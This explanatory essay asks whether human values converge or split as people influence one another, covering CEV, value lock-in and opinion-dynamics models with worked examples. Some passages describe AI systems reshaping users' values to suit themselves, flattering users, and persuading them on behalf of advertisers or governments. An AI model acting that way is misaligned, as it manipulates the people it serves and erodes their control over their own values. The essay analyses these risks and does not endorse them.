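# Do human values converge, polarize or fragment as people influence one another, and what does AI change?

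## What it means to preserve the way humanity revises its values

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals people want them to have. Most work in the field takes those goals as given. Engineers infer what people want from their instructions, choices and ratings, then train a system to provide it. But people change what they want, and over a century or two whole societies change their minds about right and wrong. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and a very powerful AI that served the prevailing values of that time might still be defending it today.

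Anyone who designs a powerful AI system therefore has to choose whether to align it with the values people hold today or with the value-updating process, meaning all the ways people come to hold, revise and pass on values: experience, argument, imitation, institutions and the succession of generations. Several proposals would align AI with the process. The aim is to keep the process running and stop AI from corrupting it, without deciding in advance which values it should lead to.

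It is an open question whether people who influence one another's values will come to share one set, split into camps, or keep changing indefinitely. AI systems now take part in this process by editing what people write, summarising what others think, giving advice and arguing for positions, and they could change the outcome.

### Why not simply use today's values?

Present values have a large advantage because they already exist, so researchers can survey them, and a person can look at what an AI is doing and say whether she approves. But present values probably contain serious mistakes, and nobody knows what those mistakes are.

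In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Abolitionists might have welcomed the end of slavery, but even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He argued that something about the far future will horrify people alive now in the same way, however well things go. He also objected to programming an AI with a short list of moral principles, because such a list leaves out most of what people care about and its proponents rarely plan for being wrong.

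How much this matters depends on how long a mistake would last. In the past, no regime could keep its values from changing. Leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, foreign armies invaded, soldiers changed sides, and written doctrine left too much open to interpretation. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI with the full range of human abilities could remove all of these weaknesses. An institution could store its founding values in AI minds, keep copies in many places, protect them with digital error correction, and consult a freshly reset copy whenever it suspected that its values had drifted. The result would be value lock-in, in which one set of values is dominant and very hard to change. The paper argues that such an institution could feasibly last for millions of years or more, though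 it makes few claims about how likely anyone is to build one.

The same techniques could protect openness. Forethought also describes an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its makers endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An institution that preserved the process of revising values would look roughly like this. But its makers would have to choose which sources of change to endorse, and they would base that choice on their present values.

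### Values, opinions and factual beliefs

Most of the evidence on how people influence one another concerns opinions or beliefs about facts, so it matters how values differ from both.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts human preferences into four layers. The layer nearest the surface contains short-term wants, such as the wish for comfort or relief. The second contains instrumental goals, which people hold because they lead to something else. The third contains commitments that belong to a person's identity, and the deepest contains abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence, which guide choices in many areas of life without dictating any one of them. Preferences in different layers can conflict. A smoker may want a cigarette but also plan to quit so that she can run again, think of herself as a parent who sets an example, and value her family's wellbeing.

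An opinion is a view on a particular question, such as whether the city should close a street to cars. It usually rests on both values and factual beliefs, so it can change while the values stay the same. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. If both saw the same convincing evidence, they would agree, without either changing their values.

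Values also tend to change more slowly. Kanwal and Tran cite research that links people's core values to the conditions they lived in when young, so that societies shift as newer generations replace older ones. An experiment that changes someone's answer on a rating scale in twenty minutes has probably changed something less deeply held than a core value, and may have changed only the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, though the odds are identical, and survey researchers find similar effects from the wording and order of questions.

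The largest difference concerns truth. Suppose a group guesses the weight of an ox. The ox has a true weight, some members have better information than others, and a scale can settle the matter. Mathematical models of such groups often include a pull towards the true answer. If the members converge, it may be partly because the evidence led each of them towards the same answer, as it would have if they had never spoken.

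Moral realists hold that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone thinks, but even if they are right, no instrument can measure those facts and no experimenter can score a group against them. So when a model or an experiment finds that groups converge on the truth, it does not show that their values would converge on moral truth. It may not show that their values would converge at all, because the same group might have stayed apart without evidence to draw its members together.

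### What the proposals protect

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for AI, and he introduced it with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. If we give him box A, he gets what he asked for but not the diamond. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to get box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this from one fact to everything. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had spent longer developing together. It would then act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky deliberately included developing together because he thought that contact with others is part of what makes people kinder. He did not want to extrapolate the person somebody would become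 by making every decision alone in a padded cell. CEV therefore contains a long-range forecast of how people revise their values.

The test for agreement is more demanding than a vote, since a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. Steering the world towards one particular outcome takes more agreement than ruling an outcome out. Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI leaves the options open. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely, by suspending itself or calling a programmer. Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this almost at once. He writes in a note in the same essay that the rules on how much agreement to require might not belong in the starting design, because humanity's extrapolated wishes ought to be free to rewrite that design.

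CEV needs some convergence, but not complete convergence. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the AI to doing what most people, after extrapolation, would predictably want in common. If nearly everyone wished not to become paperclips but agreed on little else, a cautious CEV system would block a few disasters and do little more. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find. He left open whether different sensible ways of starting the extrapolation would lead to the same outcome or to several, each satisfactory by its own standard.

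Kanwal and Tran would intervene in the process of value change as it happens, rather than in a forecast of it. They start from the claim that an AI system which acts on the world also acts on its users' preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. They treat alignment as a control problem in the engineering sense, in which the designer must keep that influence within bounds. A person's values may change, but the path of change should stay coherent, rest on sound information, win the person's endorsement on reflection, resist manipulation and leave the person better able to cope with uncertainty. These conditions apply only to the path, so two people could meet all of them and still move further apart each year. The conditions do not by themselves require convergence, and a clash between two sets of well-formed values would need some other remedy.

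Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors regard lasting disagreement about values as normal in a society and doubt that even ideal discussion would remove it. They argue that people live together anyway, through norms, institutions and local compromises that never depended on a shared morality, and that AI should be built to fit those arrangements. If they are right, a finding that values do not converge is hardly bad news, and the worry would be an AI built on the assumption that values converge, which pressed everyone towards the same ones.

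### Would reflection bring people together?

Several things support the hopeful view. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, prosperity and freedom are valuable. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about facts, or to come from errors of reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both. Over the last few centuries, opinion in much of the world has also moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women.

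In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept some of this but still expect people's values to be far apart after reflection. They argue that people agree about health because it is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want a cure for malaria. With nearly unlimited technology, they would no longer want the same things, because a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be a uniform bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

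They also think that people have not reflected very much yet, so differences in how they reflect may not have had time to pull their values apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

Past convergence does not reassure them either, because several possible explanations for it give no reason to expect it to continue. The spread of liberal values may have been a single historical trend that could have gone differently. These values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy, in which case the spread could stop when human labour loses its economic value. Or people may have adopted them under pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage after long pressure from the US government, and today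 most Mormons disapprove of polygamy.

The most fundamental part of the case concerns whether moral facts exist. If they do, careful thinkers might come to believe the same things, but the truth could be so strange that people would decline to act on it or avoid learning it. If they don't, there is little reason to expect different people's reflections to lead to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "free parameters" for questions that an ethical view must answer and that nothing outside the thinker settles. Two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine should have them.

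This counts against convergence in the ordinary sense less than it first seems to. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask for agreement that is widespread, correct and strong enough to move people to act, and they believe that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value. By that standard, a population made up entirely of utilitarians would be a failure if utilitarianism were only nearly correct, but a social scientist would still call it an astonishing consensus. They also put much of their hope in trade, because groups with different ideals might divide the available resources so that each gets most of what it wants without anyone changing their mind.

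The walking comparison also leaves out social influence, because each walker goes alone. Real people talk to, copy, argue with and marry each other, and those contacts can make their values more alike or less alike. The Mormon case, for example, is good evidence that outside pressure can change what people sincerely value within a few generations, though it is weak evidence about where private reflection would lead.

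Carlsmith (2021) argued in *On the limits of idealized values* that somebody first has to decide what counts as reflecting well. Requiring full information may not be neutral, because the order in which a person meets arguments, books and friends may change which values she ends up with, even if she eventually meets them all. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether reading it would be part of her reflection or would ruin it, and the facts about the novel do not settle the question. She cannot leave the decision to her future, wiser self either, because a procedure that turned people into fanatics would also make them approve of the procedure.

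Carlsmith concludes that people cannot spend their lives trying to approximate an idealised self. At some point they have to choose, and the choice partly makes them who they are. He does leave room for limited agreement among the many people someone might become through reflection. They may want different things, but hardly any of them will want to spend their days eating bricks. They may still agree about what to reject when they disagree about what to pursue, which fits CEV's rule that a "no" should need less support than a "yes".

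### When the AI that serves values also shapes them

Everyday use of AI makes this harder. Suppose an AI system aims to serve whatever people value and revises its picture of their values as they change. The same system talks to those people, helps to teach their children and picks out what they read, so its target depends partly on its own behaviour. It can succeed by giving people what they want or by leading them to want what is easy to give, and the goal as stated favours neither. The system can influence people's values without any bad intent, because even one that tries hard not to influence anyone has to choose its words when it summarises a debate.

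Small interventions can change behavior across a whole network. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers placed automated agents in a network of people. The agents only encouraged cooperation between certain pairs, but cooperation rose across the whole network. Most people would welcome that result, but the agents achieved it without arguing for the value of cooperation.

An obvious fix is to have the AI serve the values people would have held without it. This works well enough for crude influences such as lies, threats and addiction, because an observer can recognise the damage. It works badly when AI has changed schooling, work and friendship throughout a society. Nobody can survey the same society without AI, and a society that had banned AI would be unusual in other ways. Using people's values from a fixed date before advanced AI is at least feasible, but those people had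 no considered views about technologies they had never encountered, and fixing the date gives up on preserving the way people revise their values, which was the original aim.

Slow drift is the hardest possibility to guard against. Most people might understand and approve of each small change in values as it happens. After enough changes, the population could hold values that the people at the start would have rejected outright, and no one could identify the step where things went wrong. Feedback between people and AI could also do the reverse and lock in the views that both already hold.

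### What would count as a stable endpoint

A stable endpoint is a state of a population's values that the process reaches and then keeps. The phrase covers four different claims:

- The process settles. After some time, values stop changing.
- It settles in the same place from any start, so that a population's history makes no difference to the result.
- It returns to that place after a disturbance, such as a war, a new religion or a wave of propaganda.
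- People would endorse the result, knowing how they came to hold it.

A group's values may settle, recover from disturbances, not depend on the group's history, or have the approval of members who know the alternatives. Evidence for one of these properties is often no evidence for the others. Friends who always meet each other halfway will end up agreeing, but if an outsider shifts all their views a little, they stay shifted. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is settled, survives occasional mistakes by tourists and is approved of by nearly every driver, yet which side a country uses depends on its history. A caste system might last for centuries and recover from every revolt, though many of the people in it would condemn it if they had seen another way to live.

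Endorsement is the hardest of the four to test because people asked only after their values have changed will often endorse the change, as Carlsmith's fanatics would. It helps to ask them beforehand too, and to ask about how the change happens as well as the result. Definitions can also make endorsement harder to assess. Forethought's 2023 paper defines values as locked in once the range of values that powerful actors might adopt has become much smaller and is very unlikely to widen again. The paper acknowledges that this covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess and a thoughtful society that has deliberated for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

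The shape of the outcome is separate from its stability. In consensus, everyone ends with the same view. In polarization, people end in two opposed camps, and in fragmentation, in three or more. The fourth possibility is that values never settle. They may cycle as fashions do, drift at random, or keep changing as new technology keeps arriving.

Real populations fit these definitions only roughly, since no two people hold exactly the same values. A population can also fit different definitions on different issues, with consensus that cruelty is wrong but fragmentation over what people owe to animals. Two people who both value liberty and security may give the same survey answers but be willing to give up very different amounts of one to get the other. Survey totals can also mislead, because the share of people in each camp may stay the same year after year while individuals keep switching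 sides.

### Where AI enters the process

AI systems can play four roles in how people influence one another. An editor changes what passes between people by rewriting a message, summarising a discussion or selecting which posts a reader sees. This kind of system is an AI intermediary, and it can alter what a whole population hears even if nobody gave it a position to defend. An aggregator learns from many people's views and gives a combined view back to them. A personal assistant learns what one person likes and thinks, and advises that person accordingly. Its characteristic fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A persuader argues for a position that somebody chose beforehand.

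A single product can play all three roles in one afternoon. A chatbot might summarize a news article for a user, report what most people think about the subject, tell her that her own view is very perceptive, and then try to change her mind because an advertiser or a government has arranged it. As a first guess, aggregators would draw people towards a common middle, assistants would leave everyone where they started, and persuaders would move people towards the views of whoever pays for the persuasion.

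## When repeated averaging leads to agreement

What AI changes depends on how people influence one another's views without it. The simplest assumption is that they compromise. In the basic model, each person's view is a number, and at regular intervals everyone moves to a weighted average of their own view and the views they hear. Under fairly mild conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Much of it either builds on this model or tries to explain why real people don't behave like it.

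In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) trace the idea of repeated averaging to the social psychologist John French, who wanted a measure of social power. In 1956 he stated conditions for agreement without proving them, and Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general version, now usually called the DeGroot model, for panels of experts who need to merge their probability estimates. Each expert needs to consult only the colleagues she trusts.

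### How the averaging works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are discussing whether to close a street to cars. On a scale where 0 means never and 1 means all day, Ana starts at 0, Ben at 0.4 and Cara at 1. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of all three current opinions. Each person has a row of influence weights, listed in the order Ana, Ben, Cara, that sums to 1.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
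|---|---|---|---|
| Ana listens to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben listens to | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cara listens to | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If W is this table and x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds, the model is x(t+1) = W x(t). In the first round, Ana averages her opinion of 0 equally with Ben's 0.4 and moves to 0.2. Ben moves to 0.45 and Cara to 0.7. After the second round they hold 0.325, 0.45 and 0.575, and over further rounds their opinions approach agreement at 0.45, although Ana and Cara never speak to each other.

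An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that went into it, so the lowest opinion in the group never falls and the highest never rises. If people at the two extremes keep hearing from people nearer the middle, directly or through others, the gap between them shrinks to zero.

### What can prevent agreement

Here, a group is closed if its members give no weight to anyone outside it and it contains no smaller group with the same property. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, a population reaches consensus from every possible set of starting opinions if and only if it has exactly one closed group and opinions inside that group do not cycle. Everyone outside the group then listens to it, directly or through a chain of other people. Whether people agree does not depend on the size of the nonzero weights, though a weight of 1% leads to agreement more slowly than a weight of 50%.

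If there are two closed groups, each reaches its own agreement, and the two agreements differ except by coincidence. People who listen to both groups settle somewhere in between. A person who never changes her mind is a closed group of one, so two such people with different views are enough to prevent consensus.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the simplest case of cycling: two people who each adopt the other's last opinion will swap views forever. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this kind of outcome as polarization. There are two opinions at any moment, but neither person keeps hers. Cycling requires that the lengths of all the loops of attention in a closed group share a common factor greater than one. In this example, every loop has an even length. If even one member of the group gives some weight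 to her own current view, cycling is impossible, so it is unlikely among real people.

### Whose views count

When the group agrees, its shared opinion is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. The weight on a person's starting opinion is her overall influence, which can be very different from the weight any one listener gives her.

Another round of averaging doesn't change where the group will end up, so applying the influences to the opinions before or after a round must give the same answer. If s is the row of influences, this means s = sW, so s is a left eigenvector of W. A person's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to her (herself included), of the listener's influence times the weight the listener gives her. People are therefore more influential when influential people listen to them, and Google's PageRank uses a related calculation to rank web pages by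 the links they receive.

Ana, Ben and Cara have influences of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so they agree on 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45. If Ana becomes harder to persuade and her row changes to (0.9, 0.1, 0), her influence rises to 0.625, while Ben's falls to 0.25 and Cara's to 0.125. This happens even though the others give her opinion no more weight than before. The group now agrees on 0.225, half the earlier value.

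The same thing happens on a larger scale with a celebrity. Suppose each follower gives a weight of 1% to the celebrity's opinion and 99% to her own, while the celebrity gives all the followers together a weight of 1%. The celebrity's influence is then one half, according to a formula from Golub and Jackson, whether there are a hundred followers or a million. A single AI system that everyone consults could be in the same position.

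Surveys that count how many people listen to each person can also fail to identify who has the most influence. In a long line of people, for example, each might give a weight of 90% to the person ahead and 10% to the person behind, while the person at the front keeps 90% for herself. Her influence would be about 89%, even though only one other person listens to her directly.

### How long agreement takes

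W also determines how quickly the group reaches agreement. Some patterns of disagreement keep their shape under averaging and only shrink. If Ana is below the consensus and Cara is above it by the same amount, with Ben on it, one round under the original weights halves the disagreement. The factor by which such a pattern shrinks is an eigenvalue of W. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the case where everyone already agrees, so nothing changes. The second largest corresponds to the disagreement that shrinks most slowly, so it determines how long the group takes to agree.

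Each round of averaging multiplies the disagreement among the original three people by 0.5, so about seven rounds reduce it to 1% of its starting size. When Ana gives less weight to the others' opinions, the multiplier rises to about 0.77 and the same reduction takes about eighteen rounds. Her stubbornness also moves the final agreement towards her starting opinion.

In a large society, the disagreement that lasts longest is usually between groups. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011) studied homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, in large random networks. In these networks, people of the same type are more likely to know each other, and everyone gives equal weight to each acquaintance. People within a type come to agree almost at once, and then the gap between types closes slowly.

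With two types of equal size, homophily is the share of a person's contacts who are of her own type minus the share who are not. Each round of averaging multiplies the gap between the types by this number. If 60% of people's contacts are of their own type, homophily is 0.2 and two rounds remove 96% of the gap. If 90% are, it takes about ten rounds to remove nine-tenths of the gap, and if 99% are, it takes more than a hundred.

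Having more friends doesn't bring people to agreement sooner if the mix of types stays the same, because doubling everyone's contacts doesn't change the relative weight of each type. By contrast, a rumour that people pass on after hearing it once travels faster when people have more contacts, and homophily hardly slows it. An online platform that gave everyone many more contacts could therefore spread news much faster without bringing people's opinions together any sooner.

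Golub and Jackson open their homophily paper with polls on a factual question. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans but only 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41% and 7%. At that rate, the gap would take more than eight years to halve. This could be slow averaging between two groups whose members listen mostly to each other, or the groups might never agree, and two polls are too few to tell which explanation is right.

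A slow process can also give worse results partway through than at the start or end. Suppose 60% of a society belongs to a majority group, in which 45% of people start with the right answer to some factual question, and the rest belong to a minority in which 80% do. If everyone votes at once, the right answer wins with 59% of the vote. If they talk first, and 5% of each majority member's contacts are in the minority, the majority quickly averages its own mostly wrong views, and a vote after any of the first three rounds picks the wrong answer. From the fourth round on, enough of the minority's information has reached the majority for the right answer to win. Similarly, a survey of values taken while groups are consolidating may be a poor guide to where they are heading.

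### When people's contacts change

So far the weights have stayed fixed, but people fall out and make new friends. Moreau (2003), in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, proved that people still reach agreement if there is some fixed length of time, say a year, such that the contacts made in any period of that length together link at least one person to everyone else, directly or through a chain. The network need not be connected at every moment, and the person linked to everyone else can change from year to year. Each contact must carry at least some minimum weight, but the result holds under any rule by which people move to a point strictly between their own view and the views they hear, not just exact averaging.

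If attention is always mutual, agreement doesn't require even the fixed period, and contact can become rarer and rarer as long as it never stops linking the population together. If attention is one-way, such contact may not be enough. Suppose a traveller moves between two villages, listening in each until she has almost completely adopted its view. Only then do the villagers listen to her, briefly, when she has almost nothing new to tell them. If she stays longer and conforms more closely on each visit, the villages' views can remain apart for ever, although messages keep passing in both directions.

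When networks change over time, the outcome can also depend on the order of events. Suppose two people start at 0 and 1 and take turns moving halfway toward each other's current position. If the person at 0 goes first, they converge to two-thirds, and if the person at 1 goes first, they converge to one-third. Whoever moves first ends up farther from where she started. This is a simple model of Carlsmith's worry that the order in which a person meets arguments could decide which values she ends up with.

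### When the agreement is accurate

Repeated averaging can lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Golub and Jackson (2010) suppose that everyone starts with the true answer plus an independent random error. They show that the consensus approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that person's error continues to affect the consensus, however large the population. The errors of a small group that everyone listens to have the same effect.

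How quickly people agree need not affect how accurate they are. If everyone listens only to one person, they agree immediately but share her mistake. If each person puts 99% of the weight on her own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the population, they take a long time to agree but reach the right answer.

This result is hopeful because it holds even though the people in the model never notice that a claim they have heard from five friends may have started with one person. But it assumes that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that when some people start with no opinion, networks that would otherwise pool everyone's information may reflect only part of it. Many people will have no opinion when a new moral question arises, such as what humans owe to AI systems, and the first views they hear could matter a great deal.

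The theorem is less reassuring about values, partly because there may be no true answer. It also relies on errors being unrelated to people's positions in the network, so that they cancel out. Values that vary with influence don't cancel out in this way. Suppose half the population is rich, shares one set of values, and has twice as much influence per head as the other half. In a population of millions, no individual has a noticeable influence, so the theorem's condition holds, but the consensus still lies two-thirds of the way from the other half's average values to those of the rich.

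### What kind of endpoint this is

Under the consensus condition, people settle on a shared view that depends on both their starting opinions and the weights. If Ana, Ben and Cara have agreed on 0.45 under their original weights and an advertising campaign pushes Ben up by 0.2, they will settle again at 0.55 and stay there. The lasting shift equals the push times the influence of the person pushed. It never grows, but nothing reverses it either, because opinions stop changing once everyone shares the same view. Small pushes in one direction could therefore add up to a slow drift, with people in nearly complete agreement throughout. The model can't show whether they would endorse the result, because it includes people's positions but not what they think of how they reached them.

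Without such outside pushes, the population's views can never move outside the range they started in. Averaging can spread a moral idea that somebody already holds, but if nobody in 1800 had rejected slavery outright, no amount of averaging would have produced a society that did.

In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often represent individual values much as they represent opinions, though the review does not cover how shared values and norms spread as culture. The mathematics can easily be applied to values, even on many issues at once, but the results are harder to interpret. Closing a street for half the day is a sensible compromise, but it is not obvious what lies halfway between believing that animals have rights and believing that they have none. The basic model also has a fixed population, with no births or deaths, so it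 leaves out how one generation replaces another.

The biggest problem with the averaging model is that it produces consensus too easily. Having only one closed group is a weak requirement that most modern societies probably come close to meeting, yet people in them still disagree. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this Abelson's diversity puzzle, after Robert Abelson, who developed a version of the model in which opinions change continuously. Homophily could explain some of this disagreement by slowing convergence. If it cannot explain all of it, people must be doing something other than averaging.

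## What people who never fully move do to the outcome

In the averaging model, a stubborn agent is a person who never changes her mind, or a newspaper, creed or other source that influences people but never responds to them. If everyone else listens to a single stubborn agent, directly or through other people, that agent is the population's only closed group. The population therefore eventually agrees, and it must agree on the agent's view because that view never changes.

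The weight people give the stubborn agent affects only how long they take to reach its position. Suppose everyone gives a stubborn newspaper a weight of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 among the population in any way they like. Nobody in the population is further from the newspaper's position than the furthest person, so each round shrinks the largest gap by at least 1%. The gap halves within about 69 rounds and falls to 1% of its original size within about 460. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, proved that everyone also ends up agreeing with a lone stubborn agent when everyone else's opinion at any moment is a random yes or no.

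Now suppose Ana and Cara, from the street-closing example, both become stubborn, with Ana fixed at 0 and Cara at 1. Ben still gives each of them a weight of 0.25 and himself 0.5. His opinion moves from 0.4 to 0.45, then to 0.475, and settles at 0.5, and the three never agree. He would have ended there from any starting opinion. If he gave Ana three times as much weight as Cara, he would settle at 0.25.

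The same happens in larger populations. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a model by Taylor in which people listen to one another and to media outlets with fixed positions. If at least one outlet reaches each person, even indirectly, everyone ends up within the range of the outlets' positions, and people's starting opinions have no effect on where they end up. Two outlets fixed at 0.3 and 0.4 would draw everyone into that range, even those who started at 0 or 1.

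### When everyone keeps some weight on a starting view

Hardly anyone is completely stubborn, and hardly anyone is as open as the averaging model assumes. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, put everyone in between. A person's next opinion in their model is

a × her starting view + (1 − a) × the weighted average of the opinions she hears.

Here a is her anchoring, the weight she keeps on her starting view no matter how often she hears other people's. If a is 0, she averages as before, and if a is 1, she is stubborn. Friedkin and Johnsen used the same value for everyone, while later versions, such as that in *Opinion Dynamics*, let it vary between people. The model has an unusually long record of experiments on people, according to work cited in *Countering Election Sway* (2025).

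If Ana, Ben and Cara keep their original influence weights but each has an anchoring of 0.2, Ana settles at 0.29, Ben at 0.44 and Cara at 0.63, instead of all three meeting at 0.45. A third of the original gap between Ana and Cara remains permanently.

There is only one such resting point because two copies of the group with the same starting views and weights end up with the same opinions, even if their current opinions differ. Each round, the starting views add the same amount to both copies, so they don't affect the difference between them. Each person's opinions in the two copies then differ by an average of the previous round's differences, multiplied by 0.8. The largest difference therefore shrinks by at least a fifth every round, toward zero.

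If u is the list of starting views, the resting point satisfies x = a u + (1 − a) W x. Solving for x gives

x = a [u + (1 − a) W u + (1 − a)² W² u + …].

Ana's final opinion puts a weight of 0.2 on her own starting view, 0.16 on the starting views in her row of the table, 0.128 on those one step further along the chain, and so on. Everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the same starting views, but the weights vary from person to person, so their opinions differ.

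When a campaign pushed Ben up by 0.2 in the averaging model, the whole group moved up by 0.1 and stayed there. With anchoring, the same push leaves everyone 0.08 higher than they would have been without it after one round and about 0.01 higher after ten, and the difference eventually disappears. The effect fades because the campaign changed only Ben's current opinion, not his starting view. Raising his starting view from 0.4 to 0.6 would have permanently moved him up by 0.12 and the other two by 0.08.

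Proskurnikov and Tempo show that a population returns to a single resting point even if some people aren't anchored, as long as each of them hears, directly or through others, from someone who is. If only one person is anchored, everyone else ends up at her starting view, even if she gives it a weight of just 0.01, because no one else is anchored.

Even very weak anchoring can change where a group ends up. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018) shows that as everyone's anchoring shrinks towards zero, the group comes close to consensus, but generally not at the value that pure averaging would give. In this limit, each person's starting view is weighted by her influence times her anchoring. If Ana is twice as anchored as the others, the group approaches 0.36 instead of 0.45, even when her anchoring is two in a million and theirs is one in a million.

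Anchoring also reduces the influence of people with large audiences. In the averaging model, a celebrity had half of all the influence when each follower gave her a weight of 1%. If everyone had an anchoring of 0.1, her starting view would make up about 8% of the average final opinion.

Homophily has a different effect too. Without anchoring, a society in which people mix mostly with their own type agrees slowly. With it, part of the gap between the types never closes. If h is homophily, the share of the gap that remains is a / (1 − (1 − a)h). For two types of equal size, this gives:

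| Contacts of one's own type | Gap that remains if anchoring is 0.01 | Gap that remains if anchoring is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 36% |
| 99% | 34% | 85% |

Society also reaches this state fairly quickly. In the most divided case, with an anchoring of 0.1, the gap gets nine-tenths of the way to its final size in about 18 rounds. After that, a pollster would find the same gap year after year, even though people of both types would still be talking and listening.

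This is a possible answer to Abelson's puzzle about why people in connected societies still disagree, but it explains rather little, because the lasting disagreement comes from starting views that the modeller chose. Friedkin and Johnsen made the more interesting claim that a single rule could account for both conformity and conflict, though the sociologists who study each had argued for decades. If the people around Ana all start with one view, she moves towards it. If their views are scattered, where she ends up depends on which of them influence her most, and she may finish far from the group's average.

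### An unmoving source against anchored people

A stubborn agent wins over people who have no anchors, while anchored people keep some of their differences. To see what happens when the two meet, suppose each person gives a weight of a to her starting view, b to a source that always stays at s, and the remaining 1 − a − b to the people around her. (The letter s now stands for a position, not for influence.) Suppose also that influence is balanced, meaning that the weights each person receives from the population add up to the same total for everyone. Conversation then leaves the population's mean where it was, and only the anchors and the source can move it. If the mean starts at m₀ and is now m, then

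next m = a m₀ + b s + (1 − a − b) m.

The mean stops moving when both sides are equal, which happens at

m = (a m₀ + b s) / (a + b).

The source moves the population's mean b/(a + b) of the way to its own position, where a is the weight people give their anchors and b is the weight they give the source. If a is 0, the mean moves all the way, as it did with the newspaper. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, it moves about 9% of the way. Only the ratio of the weights affects the final mean, so a source with very little weight can still move it more than halfway if people's anchors have even less. If influence isn't balanced, the formula holds for an average that weights people by their influence.

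It would be hard to tell from early data whether people are anchored. In the first round, the mean moves 1% of the way towards the source in either case. After twenty rounds, it has moved 18% of the way in the population without anchors and 8% in the anchored one. By then the anchored population has almost finished moving, while the other still has most of the way to go. The same arithmetic applies if the source is a party with a fixed programme, a scripture, or an AI system that everyone consults and nobody retrains.

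### Random meetings and opinions that never settle

In the models so far, everyone hears from all of her contacts in every round. Real people meet one at a time and partly by chance, which changes the result if there are stubborn agents on both sides. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, modelled a society in which ordinary people meet others at random times and move part of the way towards the view of whoever they just met. A few stubborn agents, who might be leaders, parties or media, never move. If stubborn agents with different views can reach an ordinary person through any chain of contacts, her opinion fluctuates for ever, and she never reaches lasting agreement with anyone else.

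The simplest case has one ordinary person between two stubborn agents, one at 0 and the other at 1. She is equally likely to meet either of them, and each time she moves halfway towards the one she meets. If we write her opinion as a binary fraction, each meeting shifts all the digits one place to the right and puts a new digit in front, 0 or 1 depending on whom she met. After many meetings, the digits are as random as coin tosses, so her opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Now and then she meets the same agent ten times in a row and ends up almost fully agreeing with it, then moves halfway towards the other agent when they next meet. If she moved only a tenth of the way at each meeting, her opinion would still never settle, but it would stay closer to the middle, typically within 0.11 instead of 0.29.

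Her average opinion over time does settle at 0.5, where Ben's opinion settled between a stubborn Ana and a stubborn Cara. If two ordinary people stand in a line between the stubborn agents, their long-run averages are one-third and two-thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues also studied large societies that mix quickly and have few links to stubborn agents. Most people's opinions in these societies have nearly the same long-run average and fluctuate by nearly the same amount, wherever the people are in the network. They may still disagree at any given time, because their opinions can fluctuate almost independently.

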